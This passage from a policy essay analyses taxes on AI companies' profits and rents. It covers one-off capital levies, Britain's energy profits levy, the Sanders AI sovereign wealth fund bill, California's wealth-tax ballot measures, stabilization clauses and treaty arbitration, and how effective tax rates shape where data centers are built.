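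Both conditions are difficult to meet in a democracy. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, Eichengreen (1989) argues that property owners resist a levy, and that the resulting delay gives them time to move their capital abroad and lets the emergency that justified the levy fade from memory. The successes Eichengreen finds are cases like Japan after the Second World War, where parts of the democratic process were suspended and an outside power imposed the tax, so later Japanese governments could escape most of the blame.

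Keen (2013), writing for the International Monetary Fund, warns that a surprise levy makes people doubt the rest of the tax system. A government that has taxed old wealth without warning might also cancel deductions for investments that companies have already made. That would be a serious threat to AI developers carrying forward large losses. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, notes that many surveys of these levies date from the middle of the 20th century, so their evidence is a weak guide to what a modern tax authority could collect.

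Supporters of an AI levy could reply that taxing those who profit most from AI sets no precedent, because the arrival of machines able to do most human work is as exceptional as a world war. That might reassure investors in housing or railways. It would do less to reassure investors in the next generation of AI, who would expect the same politicians to call that generation exceptional too and impose another levy.

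### Britain's energy profits levy

Britain has raised a temporary tax on oil and gas profits twice and extended it three times. In May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, the government added a 25 percent Energy Profits Levy to the 40 percent tax that North Sea producers already paid. The levy was due to end by December 2025. In November 2022 the government raised it to 35 percent and extended it to March 2028. In March 2024 it extended the levy by another year. After winning that year's election, Labour raised the levy to 38 percent, bringing producers' total rate to 78 percent, and extended it to March 2030.

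A company that had invested before the levy was in much the same position as the company at the start of this section. If it spent £100 million, ordinary tax relief could cover about £46 million. Receipts of £130 million would have given it a gain of about £24 million if taxed at 40 percent, but left it with a loss of about £25 million when taxed at 78 percent.

The levy treated new investment far more generously. A special allowance raised the relief to about £91 for every £100 that a taxpaying company spent, so the company risked about £9. Even after the government abolished the main allowance in November 2024, the relief was still worth about £84. At those rates, a project that cost £100 million would break even with receipts of £72 million. In principle, the levy encouraged producers with taxable profits to invest more.

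If those producers still invested less, they probably didn't trust the rates and allowances to last, or something unrelated to tax had changed. North Sea production had been falling since 1999, energy prices dropped after 2022, and Labour opposed new exploration licenses, so a fall in total investment is poor evidence of what the levy did. Companies without profits were also worse off than these figures imply, because they had to wait for their relief.

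In November 2025 the government announced a permanent tax to replace the levy when it ended. The new tax would take 35 percent of revenue above fixed price thresholds. Producers would then know in advance how much extra tax they would owe if prices spiked, as long as later governments did not change the formula.

### Half the shares of AI companies

The Sanders bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a capital levy on AI companies that would also affect their future investment. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. *An End to AI Competition?*, an American Action Forum paper that opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the fund. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates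 that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

For money that investors have already spent, this is a pure levy. Afterward the fund would own half of each company and share its later gains and losses. For projects that a company pays for out of its own profits, the fund's stake would have the same effect as Brown's tax at 50 percent. Unlike Brown's government, which was a silent partner, the fund would appoint directors to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the other shareholders' expense.

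Projects that a company pays for by selling shares would fare much worse. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*) requires a company to give the fund one new share for every share it later issues, including shares it pays to employees. To raise $100 million, the company would have to issue $200 million worth of shares. If the project's receipts were worth $130 million, existing shareholders would lose $70 million. The project would need receipts of $200 million to break even, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead. If the bill had been in force in November, Anthropic would have owed the fund new shares worth $91.6 billion, the same amount it raised from the public.

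The tax is one-time for each company but permanent for the industry, because a new company would owe nothing until its AI sales passed $200 million and would then owe half of itself. In the earlier example, a venture costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1.5 billion. If success means giving up half the company, that chance is worth $75 million, and investors would not fund the venture. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) points out how many companies might count as AI companies. The definition covers data centers, computing equipment and advanced robots as well as large models.

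Opponents and supporters disagree about whether a levy paid in shares is a tax. A legal commentary published by Reason (2026) calls it an expropriation of property. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends payment in shares by citing a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The loss to an investor deciding whether to fund a new company is the same whatever the levy is called.

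Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. But investors can't assume that only one party supports the idea, because Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has also proposed taking government stakes in AI companies, without saying how large they would be.

### California's levy and the ban that followed

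In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. A founder with $10 billion in AI shares would have owed $500 million. According to *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026), 52.8 percent of voters opposed it. Wealthy opponents spent $378.4 million on defeating it and on related measures, while its supporters raised $33.5 million.

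California's ballot measure to tax billionaires' wealth was meant to solve the problem of delay that Eichengreen describes. The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, so a billionaire could not escape it by moving during the campaign. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, began cutting ties with the state in anticipation of the tax. Voters rejected the measure, but the threat of a tax remained. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), supporters called the vote "only round one" and said they would return in 2028 if patients still needed protection.

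Proposition 42, on the same ballot, was an attempt to prevent that. Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026) relays an Associated Press report of November 13 that the measure was set to pass, leading by 2.6 percentage points with about 96 percent of votes counted. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires were the measure's main funders.

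The measure amends California's constitution to forbid new state taxes on owning personal property, including business interests, financial assets and intellectual property (text in GrowSF, *The Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act of 2026*, 2026). The state could therefore no longer tax people for owning shares in an AI company, or tax the company on the value of its models. It also forbids taxes based on what people did, or where they lived, before the tax took effect. The legislature can still backdate a tax by up to a year in a declared emergency if it spends the revenue on that emergency.

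The measure protects AI investors less than it appears to. California may still tax profits, and a permanent 60 percent tax on a company's future profits would reduce the value of its shares by about as much as taking 60 percent of them. The ban on backdating also does not stop the state from raising the tax on next year's profits from a data center that a company built last year. Legally, that is a tax on future income, but it is the broken promise that Kydland and Prescott predicted. The measure does not bind the federal government.

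California's voters can also repeal the amendment by a simple majority, the same margin that passed it. Supporters of a wealth tax would have to persuade voters to lift the ban as well, which makes their task harder but far from impossible. In *Proposition 42* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office expects it to become only "somewhat harder" for the state to raise taxes. The ban also rules out mild taxes on wealth as well as harsh ones. Yu and colleagues note that many Democratic leaders who disliked Proposition 40 had wanted a better-designed tax on the wealthy, but those leaders can no longer write one that falls on assets.

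### Whether an early tax would reassure investors

Dario Amodei has suggested the opposite, that the rich should accept a tax now to avoid a worse one later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned billionaires in January 2026 that if they don't support a good tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In June, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that Amodei's company had proposed a tax on AI companies to help people who lose their jobs.

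To test this logic, suppose investors in the example from the start of this section fear that the government will one day take 60 percent of a project's receipts. The table shows their average gain if there is no tax when they build, and if there is already a 25 percent rent tax that gives immediate relief for costs.

| Chance of the later 60% tax | Average gain with no early tax ($ million) | Average gain with the early 25% tax ($ million) |
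|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| 23% | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| 40% | −1.2 | 4.3 |

If the early tax reduced the chance of the later one from 40 to 10 percent, investors would gain an average of $18 million from a project they would otherwise have refused. If the chance of the later tax were above about 23 percent, they would prefer the early tax even if it did nothing to prevent the later one, because the government would already have paid a quarter of their costs. But if investors saw only a 10 percent chance of a harsh later tax to begin with, the early tax would make them worse off, especially if it gave later governments an existing tax to increase.

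Norway and Britain both had special taxes on North Sea oil profits before 2022, but only Britain added a windfall tax on oil companies that year. Norway has taxed oil profits at about 78 percent for decades, with generous relief for costs, while Britain's special rate was 40 percent. A standing tax may bring stability only if voters think it takes enough when profits rise sharply. That would favor a higher rate with full relief for costs over the low rate that companies would probably choose. The comparison is less certain because the Norwegian state also owns much of the country's oil industry.

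Public ownership might discourage later taxes. If a public fund owned half of an AI company, half of every extra dollar of profit tax would come out of the fund's share. A government could discourage later taxes in this way without the Sanders bill's tax on new share issues, for instance by buying shares at the market price.

### How to find out

Share prices could help researchers measure how much investors fear a later tax. Sanders previewed the plan on June 1, 2026 and published the bill on June 18, so researchers could check whether listed companies with AI sales above $200 million lost value on those days compared with similar companies the bill would not cover. A relative fall would show that investors took the threat seriously. Researchers would need to follow the companies' later orders for chips and data centers to learn whether the threat also changed what they built.

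The North Sea allows a more direct test, because some companies operate on both the British and Norwegian sides and sell at similar prices. Researchers could compare the projects each company approved on each side after every change to the levy, using only companies that could claim the British relief at once. If those companies turned down British projects that were profitable under the published rates, distrust would likely explain it. Temporary tax breaks drew investment to Norway until the end of 2022, which would complicate the comparison for the levy's first months.

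Amodei's claim needs evidence from more countries. Many governments considered windfall taxes when energy prices rose in 2022, and some already had taxes that took more as profits grew. If those governments were less likely to add a surprise levy than others with similar budgets and similar public anger, an early rent tax on AI would probably reassure investors. If they were just as likely to add one, investors would be right to expect further taxes after an early one.

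## Whether contracts and investment treaties can protect investors from later taxes

Investors who doubt that a government will keep taxes steady can ask for a promise that someone outside the government will enforce. Oil and mining companies often get a **stabilization clause**, a contract term that protects an investor against later changes in tax or other law. Foreign investors can sometimes rely on a treaty between their own country and the one where they invest.

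### Freezing the law or restoring the bargain

*Contractual Assurances of Fiscal Stability* (Daniel and Sunley, 2008), a paper for an International Monetary Fund conference, describes two common forms of fiscal stability clause. One freezes the tax law, so the company keeps paying under the rules in force when it signed. The other lets the new tax apply but requires the government to change other terms of the contract so that the company is as well off as before.

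In the last section's example, investors lost $23 million because the government raised its tax from 25 to 60 percent after they had built the project. If a clause had frozen the law, they would have gained $22.5 million as planned. Under the other clause, they would have paid the 60 percent tax, but the government would have owed them $45.5 million, enough to restore the planned gain.

Both forms are harder to apply in practice. Officials applying a frozen law may have to use rules that nobody in the tax office remembers. In Timor-Leste, some oil companies kept paying tax under Indonesian law as it stood on October 25, 1999, after the country became independent.

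Compensation for a tax increase is hard to set in advance. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion and profit of $200 million. Raising the profit tax by 10 percentage points costs it $20 million, which the government can offset by cutting a revenue tax by two points. If revenue then rises to $1.5 billion while costs stay the same, the higher profit tax costs the company $70 million and the cut saves it only $30 million.

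A government can put a promise about future taxes in a statute, but a later parliament can repeal the statute. A contract is stronger if the government has the legal power to sign it, agrees to international arbitration, and gives up its immunity from enforcement. Parliament can still change the tax, but the government then has to compensate the investor.

### What investors pay and what governments regret

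From 1980, Chile offered foreign investors protection from tax increases in return for a higher rate. They could fix their combined rate on profits and dividends at 42 percent for ten years, while others paid 35 percent. If the only risk was an increase to 60 percent, the guarantee would be worth taking if the chance of that increase was above 28 percent. But investors could also give up the guarantee once, at a time of their choosing. Mining companies generally kept it while they were making losses, when the higher rate cost them nothing, and gave it up once they had taxable profits. AI developers that are still losing money could use such an offer in the same way.

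Daniel and Sunley suggest that shareholders who can spread the risk of later taxes across many investments might do better to accept that risk in exchange for a lower tax. Spreading the risk is easier with a copper mine in one country than with AI companies, which several governments might tax at the same time.

Governments have tended to regret these promises when prices rose. Zambia began privatizing its copper mines in 1997, when copper was cheap and the country badly needed investment. It promised investors a royalty of 0.6 percent and an income tax of 25 percent. The investors rebuilt the mines. By 2007 copper prices had reached record levels, but the government was collecting very little. In 2008 it canceled every agreement and introduced a windfall tax, although the contracts provided for international arbitration. It dropped the windfall tax the next year, after copper prices fell.

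Tanzania made its tax on gold mining too generous. Companies could add 15 percent a year to development costs they had not yet deducted, much like the interest in Garnaut and Clunies Ross's rent tax, and could also deduct the interest on their loans. A mine financed by borrowing at 10 percent could therefore earn 25 percent a year before it owed any income tax. Tanzania became Africa's third-largest gold producer but collected little from the new mines. It ended the allowance for new contracts in 2001, but companies with stabilization clauses kept theirs until 2007, when they reportedly agreed to give it up. A rent tax on AI would involve similar technical choices, and a stabilization clause signed early would lock in any that turned out too generous.

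Companies rarely go to arbitration over these clauses, because doing so usually ends their relationship with the government. Daniel and Sunley think the clauses' main benefit is that a government can't be sure a company won't go to arbitration.

### How treaties reach taxes

Most investment treaties require governments to compensate foreign investors for expropriation, which includes both outright seizure and measures that destroy nearly all of an investment's value. They also require "fair and equitable treatment," which arbitrators often interpret as ruling out drastic changes to the terms on which someone invested. Investors can bring claims themselves, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank.

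Many treaties contain a tax carve-out, which excludes taxes from most of these protections but usually not from the rule on expropriation. A company challenging a windfall tax then has to show that the tax amounts to expropriation, which is much harder than showing that it was unfair.

### Ecuador's levy on oil revenue

In April 2006 Ecuador passed Law 42, which took 50 percent of oil companies' revenue above a reference price based on the oil price when each company signed its contract. In October 2007 Ecuador raised the share to 99 percent. If the reference price was $25 a barrel, the market price was $60 and production cost $15, the levy would have taken $17.50 of the company's $45 profit per barrel at first, and $34.65 after the increase.

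Ecuador cancelled the contract of Occidental, an American company, in May 2006 because Occidental had transferred part of its rights without permission. In 2012 the arbitrators found the cancellation disproportionate. They also decided that the Law 42 levy was unfair and that it was not a tax, so the tax carve-out in the US-Ecuador treaty did not apply. They therefore calculated Occidental's loss as if the levy did not exist, and awarded $1.77 billion. A review committee later cut this to about $1.06 billion because Occidental was entitled to only 60 percent of the investment.

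Burlington, a subsidiary of the American company ConocoPhillips, claimed under the same treaty, but the arbitrators treated Law 42 as a tax and would not consider whether it was fair. They also found that it was not an expropriation. *Burlington v. Ecuador*, a commentary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports the majority's reasoning that a windfall tax is unlikely to destroy the investment as a whole because it falls on only part of the profits.

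Burlington won instead on Ecuador's takeover of the oilfields, which was an expropriation. IISD's *ICSID tribunal awards roughly USD380 million in compensation for illegal expropriation* says that Ecuador seized Burlington's oil when the company refused to pay the levy, then took over the oilfields after the company suspended work. According to ConocoPhillips, as reported in OE Digital's *Court sides with ConocoPhillips*, the arbitrators counted Burlington's contractual right to compensation for Law 42 as part of what Ecuador had taken. The stabilization clause therefore had value even though the claim against the tax itself failed.

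Perenco, Burlington's partner in the same oilfields, claimed under France's investment treaty with Ecuador, which allowed the arbitrators to consider whether the levy was fair. In 2014 they accepted it at 50 percent but found it unfair at 99 percent. Perenco eventually won about $449 million, which a review committee reduced slightly. Both that award and Burlington's $380 million were before deductions for environmental damage.

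Murphy, an American company with a small stake in another oilfield, won about $20 million in 2016. The arbitrators in its case also accepted the levy at 50 percent and rejected it at 99 percent, after deciding that Law 42 was not a tax. Murphy had sold its stake in 2009, so its award covered only the levy, while the much larger awards also covered lost oilfields.

The Burlington majority's reasoning gives little protection to quasi-rents. In the earlier example, where one of ten companies succeeded, a 50 percent tax left the winner with $550 million on an investment of $100 million. Arbitrators who looked only at the winner would be unlikely to call this an expropriation, even though none of the ten companies would have invested if they had expected the tax. A claim of unfair treatment would suit the investors better, if the treaty allowed one.

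### Europe's solidarity contribution

In October 2022, five months after Britain introduced its energy profits levy, the European Union required its members to tax the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies for 2022, 2023 or both. The tax took at least 33 percent of any profit more than 20 percent above a company's average for the previous four years. A company that had averaged €100 million and then earned €300 million would owe at least €59 million. Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis* reports that the European Commission estimated the tax could raise €28.7 billion in total.

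The formula would be severe for AI developers because it treated a negative average as zero. If a developer lost $5 billion in each of four years and then earned $20 billion, the whole $20 billion would count as surplus unless ordinary tax rules let the developer deduct the earlier losses. Without that deduction, the developer would owe $6.6 billion despite having made no profit over the five years.

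Energy companies in Belgium, Ireland and Italy have challenged the contribution in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 153/26* (2026) reported that Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court, concluded in October 2026 that it was lawful because it was exceptional and temporary. He also considered it an emergency measure that did not harmonize national taxes, so it did not need every government's consent. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, and taz's *Klage von Energiekonzernen* (2026) reported that they had not yet ruled. In November, Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) described lawyers' advice that a new windfall tax on oil and gas could also avoid national vetoes. Rantos's argument would be harder to apply to a permanent tax on AI.

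The refining group Klesch has instead gone to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. ICSID's *Decision on Bifurcation* (2025) puts its claims against the EU, Denmark and Germany at a total of €175.5 million. The three respond that the contribution falls under the treaty's exception for taxes, and that the war in Ukraine made it necessary for their security. If either argument succeeds, Klesch can claim only for expropriation, which would be hard to prove under the Burlington majority's reasoning.

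The arbitrators decided by majority to hear these objections together with the rest of the case. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) set the last main written arguments for April and July 2026, and the timetable scheduled the hearing to end in January 2027. The EU left the treaty in June 2025, as International Arbitration Attorney records, but investments made before then remain protected for 20 years.

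### Promises to data center investors

In February 2026 India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centers. They would have to serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. Indian companies running the data centers would still owe tax. If such a company belonged to the same group as its foreign customer, the tax authorities would accept a reported profit of 15 percent on its costs.

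A later Indian parliament could shorten the tax holiday, and investment treaties would offer little protection. In 2012 India changed its tax law retroactively, and later used the change to tax the British oil company Cairn Energy on a 2006 reorganization. Arbitrators awarded Cairn $1.2 billion in 2020 under India's treaty with Britain, and India repealed the retroactive tax the next year. By then India had ended most of its older investment treaties, and its 2016 model for new ones excludes taxation. The United States has no investment treaty with India, so American cloud companies would have no direct treaty claim.

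Gulf governments have made even longer promises. In 2004 Dubai promised companies in its financial center 50 years without tax. The UAE's federal government introduced a 9 percent corporate tax in 2023, and companies in zones like Dubai's financial center keep the zero rate only on income that meets certain conditions. Since January 2025, large multinationals there have had to pay at least 15 percent. Saudi Arabia offers foreign companies' regional headquarters 30 years without income tax, but the exemption covers only the headquarters' own activities, which would not include a data center's sales.

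These promises also cover only taxes imposed by the country that made them. If most of the rent goes to the American owners of an AI model, another country's tax holiday for the data center running it does not prevent Congress from taxing that rent.

### American companies and American taxes

Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, so an American company can't use one against a tax imposed by the United States. Many foreign shareholders in American AI companies can't either. SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi have invested in OpenAI, but the United States has no investment treaty with Japan or the United Arab Emirates.

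Congress cannot stop a later Congress from raising a tax, but the government may owe damages if the increase breaks a contract it has signed. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded investors to take over failing savings banks by promising favorable accounting rules, which Congress then withdrew. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government was liable for breaking these contracts. In *Centex v. United States* (2005), an appeals court awarded damages for a tax deduction that Congress had taken away from investors in such deals. Congress had aimed that change at the deals, so a general increase in corporate tax would probably not have led to damages. A federal contract could therefore protect an AI company against a special tax on AI more easily than against a rent tax on every industry.

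The Constitution limits states more directly, by forbidding them to impair contracts. But a contract that limits one tax doesn't stop a state from imposing others. In 2023 Virginia offered the largest data center investors an exemption from sales tax on equipment until 2050. Its lawmakers have since approved a tax on data centers' electricity use.

### Whether governments should offer such protection

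The main objection to stabilization clauses is that they prevent a government from responding to gains nobody foresaw. If a government agreed in 2026 to fix AI companies' tax rate for 20 years, and their profits turned out ten times larger than expected, it could not raise the rate without compensating the companies or breaking its promise, as Zambia did. This would be true even if the profits came from replacing the country's own workers.

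A contract clause that fixes a tax is more likely to last if the tax already takes more when profits are high. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, warns in its guidance against mining and oil contracts that leave a government with little or no revenue during long periods of production. A rent tax raises revenue once a project earns more than the normal return, so a clause fixing its rate and its relief for costs would be easier to defend than one fixing a low tax. Daniel and Sunley also suggest limiting clauses to a set number of years. Ten years might be enough for a data center, since its chips will need replacing before then.

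It is still unclear whether stabilization clauses increase investment. *Fiscal Stabilization in Oil and Gas Contracts*, a survey of 20 countries, finds that tax terms often change anyway, and the oil price is an obvious cause. Countries that offer the clauses are often those that investors trust least, so comparing their investment with that of other countries would understate the clauses' effect. Zambia and Tanzania attracted investment with clauses and low taxes together, so the two effects are hard to separate.

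Chile's old law allows a better test, because it guaranteed the tax rate for 20 years instead of 10 if an investment exceeded $50 million. If investors valued the longer guarantee, unusually many projects would have cost just over that amount. Researchers would then need to check whether companies had built more or only combined smaller projects to qualify. For AI, a government could offer every data center the same tax rate and use a lottery to choose which ones get a contract guaranteeing it. Any difference in investment between the two groups would be due to the guarantee.

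## How tax rates decide where and whether to build

Even a company that trusts every government to keep its tax promises has to choose where to build, and some governments take more of its profit than others. A tax that would not stop the company from building can therefore still determine where it builds, a choice Brown's proof doesn't cover.

### Two rates for two decisions

In work published from 1998 onward, the economists Michael Devereux and Rachel Griffith separated a company's decision about where to build from its decision about how much to build. The company first picks one of a few possible sites, because building the same plant at all of them would be unprofitable.

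A company chooses the site that leaves it the most profit after tax, so its choice depends on the average effective tax rate. It then keeps adding servers until the last one only just pays for itself, so the amount it builds depends on the marginal effective tax rate.

Devereux and Griffith, in *Evaluating tax policy for location decisions*, showed that the average rate is a weighted mean of the marginal rate and the statutory rate, which is the rate written in the law. Devereux (2003), in *Measuring Taxes on Income from Capital*, derives the formula. Without shareholders' personal taxes, it is

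average rate = (c/p) × marginal rate + (1 − c/p) × statutory rate

Here p is the project's yearly return before tax, after allowing for wear on the equipment. The cost of capital, c, is the lowest return before tax that would make the project worthwhile. If a project only breaks even, p equals c, and its average tax rate equals its marginal rate. The more profitable the project, the closer its average rate comes to the statutory rate.

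Suppose a project returns 20 percent a year, its investors need 5 percent, and the company can deduct the whole cost immediately (full expensing). As in Brown's proof, the tax does not raise the return the project needs, so c stays at 5 percent and the marginal rate is zero. The statutory rate gets a weight of three quarters, so the average rate is 18.75 percent if the statutory rate is 25 percent, and 37.5 percent if it is 50 percent. Doubling the statutory rate makes other countries' sites more attractive without making the company less willing to add servers at a site it has already chosen.

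Suppose a project would earn $30 million of rent in one country, which taxes rent at 50 percent, and $22 million in another, which taxes it at 15 percent. The company would keep $15 million in the first country and $18.7 million in the second, so it builds in the second. If the first country had been the only option, the company would have built there, because the project would still have been profitable after tax. A tax that is neutral within one country can therefore still affect which country a company chooses.

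The move wastes $8 million. The first country loses the $15 million it would have collected, while the company gains $3.7 million and the second country collects $3.3 million. The first country could have kept the project with any tax rate below about 37.7 percent.

*The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location* (Bares, Devereux and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such losses could be among 34 rich countries. In its model, a company would put a project in Ireland for a 20 percent return before tax even if the same project would return almost 24 percent in Germany. Across all pairs of countries, the average gap in pre-tax returns that taxes can outweigh is 1.15 percentage points. If every country switched to a tax like Brown's at its present rate, the marginal rate would fall to zero, but the gap would only shrink to 0.93 points. Giving every country the same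 statutory rate would cut it to 0.47 points, even if their deduction rules didn't change.

A minimum tax could also narrow the differences if it is high enough. In 2021 more than 140 countries agreed on a minimum of 15 percent for large multinationals, although only 59 had introduced any part of it by January 2026. Bares and colleagues estimate that this minimum slightly widens the average gap, to 1.26 points, because it limits profit shifting, which had lowered companies' taxes most in high-tax countries. A 25 percent minimum would reduce the gap to 0.56 points but discourage more investment.

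### What companies have done

Devereux and Griffith's *Taxes and the location of production* (1998) studied how American companies chose where to produce in Europe. A one-point increase in Britain's average tax rate reduced a company's chance of choosing Britain by about one percentage point. The effect was about three quarters of a point for Germany and one third of a point for France. Their 2002 review, *The impact of corporate taxation on the location of capital*, adds that the marginal tax rate had no significant effect on this choice, as their theory predicts.

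Taxes did not significantly affect whether the companies produced in Europe at all. This suggests that a country that imposes a tax alone risks losing projects to its neighbors, while a tax across the whole region would drive away fewer. The companies also preferred to locate near others in their industry that did research, which is a reason to expect AI developers to tolerate somewhat higher taxes in California.

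Other studies measure foreign direct investment, the money companies put into businesses they control abroad. Bares and colleagues use a 2011 review by Feld and Heckemeyer, which found that a one-percentage-point increase in the average rate reduces this investment by about 2.5 percent. In the earlier example, raising the statutory rate from 25 to 50 percent raised the average rate by 18.75 points. That would reduce foreign direct investment by almost half, if the relationship held for such a large increase.

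The figure is hard to apply to data centers because foreign direct investment includes purchases of existing companies, which build nothing new, and leaves out factories that a foreign company finances with local loans. Devereux and Griffith don't give a single elasticity because studies measure such different things. One study they review found that cutting a country's tax rate from 20 to 10 percent would increase American companies' capital there by 65 percent. Another, which accounted for wages, infrastructure and market size, found no significant effect of tax. Studies of where companies do research also have conflicting results.

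### Choosing a site for a data center

Companies usually look for electricity before tax breaks. Electricity makes up about three quarters of a typical data center's operating costs, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a report for the state of Georgia. Companies first rule out places with a high risk of natural disasters, poor infrastructure or expensive power, and typically consider tax incentives only once they have a short list. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) notes that the trade press consistently names "speed-to-power", meaning how soon a site can get electricity, as the dominant factor.

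Taxes can still decide which short-listed site a company chooses. Georgia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2018, and Justice and Shepherd attribute 30 percent of the state's recent data center construction to the exemption. A 2022 evaluation had assumed 90 percent, a figure taken from a study of Virginia. An exemption attracts fewer projects once neighboring states offer one too. Justice and Shepherd's *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025) finds that the share of construction attributable to Minnesota's exemption fell from 50 percent to 24 percent as other states offered easier terms.

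These shares of construction imply a rough elasticity. Sales taxes in Georgia come to about 7 percent. If equipment makes up 80 percent of a data center's cost, the exemption saves about 5.6 percent of the total. Losing 30 percent of construction because of a 5.6 percent rise in cost would mean an elasticity of about 5. This is near the low end of the 4 to 14 range that Bares and colleagues cite for how investment in general responds to its after-tax cost. But much of the construction Georgia lost would probably have gone to nearby states, so the national elasticity should be lower.

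The estimates for Georgia and Minnesota come from comparing states over time while allowing for differences in wages and electricity prices. They could be too high if states introduced exemptions when companies were already planning to build there. Others think they are too low. Stephen Hartka, an official at Virginia's economic development agency, told TIME that incentives had brought the "overwhelming majority" of the state's data centers (*Why Tax Breaks for Data Centers Could Backfire on States*). His agency administers the exemption, so it has an interest in crediting it. Hill's *Welcome the Plants, Question the Abatements* cites Timothy Bartik's 2018 estimate that business incentives in general tip between 2 and 25 percent of location decisions.

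### American taxes on an AI data center

In July 2025, Congress made the federal tax much more generous to new investment. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently allows companies to deduct the full cost of chips, servers and most other equipment in the year they start using it, if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. The building that houses the equipment generally doesn't qualify, so companies deduct its cost over 39 years.

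The act also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, which companies had been required to deduct over five years. They must still deduct the cost of foreign research over 15 years. At a 5 percent interest rate, a company with enough taxable profit saves $21 million in federal tax on $100 million of American research, but the tax savings on the same research done abroad have a present value of only about $14.5 million.

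The table applies Devereux's formula to a data center that returns 20 percent a year and whose investors require at least 5 percent. Equipment makes up 80 percent of the cost and loses a quarter of its value each year, while the building loses about 3 percent. The calculation leaves out inflation, borrowing and state income taxes, and assumes the company has other profits from which to deduct its costs.

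| Tax rules | Marginal rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21% federal tax, with equipment deducted on the ordinary schedule | 13% | 19% |
| Current federal law | 5% | 17% |
| Current federal law and a 7% sales tax on equipment | 28% | 23% |
| Current federal law and a 30% rent tax with full refunds | 5% | 34% |

Immediate deduction cuts the marginal rate by more than half but barely changes the average rate, so it encourages companies to build larger data centers in America more than it encourages them to choose America. The sales tax raises the marginal rate sharply because companies pay it again each time they replace their chips. This supports the argument in the National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* that exempting such equipment is ordinary tax policy rather than a special favor.

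The rent tax in the last row takes 30 percent of what remains after federal tax and the normal return. It leaves the marginal rate unchanged but doubles the average rate. A foreign site with the same rules and no rent tax could then compete with the American one even if it returned only about 16 percent before tax instead of 20 percent.

Borrowing would lower these rates. If the company borrowed 35 percent of the cost at 5 percent interest, its marginal rate under current law would fall to about −5 percent, a small subsidy, and its average rate to about 15 percent. A developer with no taxable profit would usually face a higher marginal rate than the table shows, because it would have to carry its deductions forward without interest.

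The average rate also depends on how profitable the data center is. One that leases computing power to developers in a competitive market might return only 7 percent. The rent tax would take about 0.4 percentage points of that return, compared with 3.5 points from the data center that returns 20 percent. If most of the rent from AI goes to the companies that own the models, a rent tax will have little effect on where cloud companies build data centers, and more effect on where developers locate their research and the ownership of their models.

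### Rents that cannot move

A government can safely tax the part of a project's rent that the company would lose by leaving. In the example with two countries, the company could earn $30 million before tax in the first country but would be left with $18.7 million if it moved. The other $11.3 million depends on staying, so the first country can take up to that amount. If the project were mining a gold deposit, the whole $30 million would depend on staying, and the tax rate could approach 100 percent.

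For a data center, electricity is often the hardest thing to find elsewhere. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) lists other limits on very large sites, including cooling, terrain, protected land and the risk of floods or droughts. These conditions change slowly, so good sites can stay scarce for years.

Suppose two countries could host the same project, but the one with the 15 percent tax could supply power only two years after the other. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the $30 million of rent would be worth $24.8 million there, or $21.1 million after tax. The country with power available now could therefore tax the rent at almost 30 percent without losing the project. If the company were racing a rival, the delay might cost it far more than the interest, and that country could set an even higher tax.

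However, the AI company may not earn this rent. If several companies want the same site, its owner can raise the price until the winning company is hardly better off than it would be elsewhere. The government would then need to tax the landowner, or the electricity supplier if it received the rent instead. A tax on the AI company's remaining rent could still drive the project away.

A state's advantage may also last only until others catch up. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, find that Virginia gained the most new data centers from 2023 to 2025, around 30 a year. Companies' announced plans would put Texas first from 2028 to 2030, with an average of 155 a year, although many of those projects will never go ahead. Having existing data centers that can't move gives Virginia little power to tax new ones.

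AI companies can move their servers more easily than their customers. If a country taxed the rent that AI companies earn from its residents, a company would owe the same tax wherever it ran its models. It could avoid the tax only by giving up those customers, which it would not want to do while it was earning rent from them. The difficulty would be deciding how much of a company's worldwide research cost to deduct from its sales in each country.

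### Tests from states that end their tax breaks

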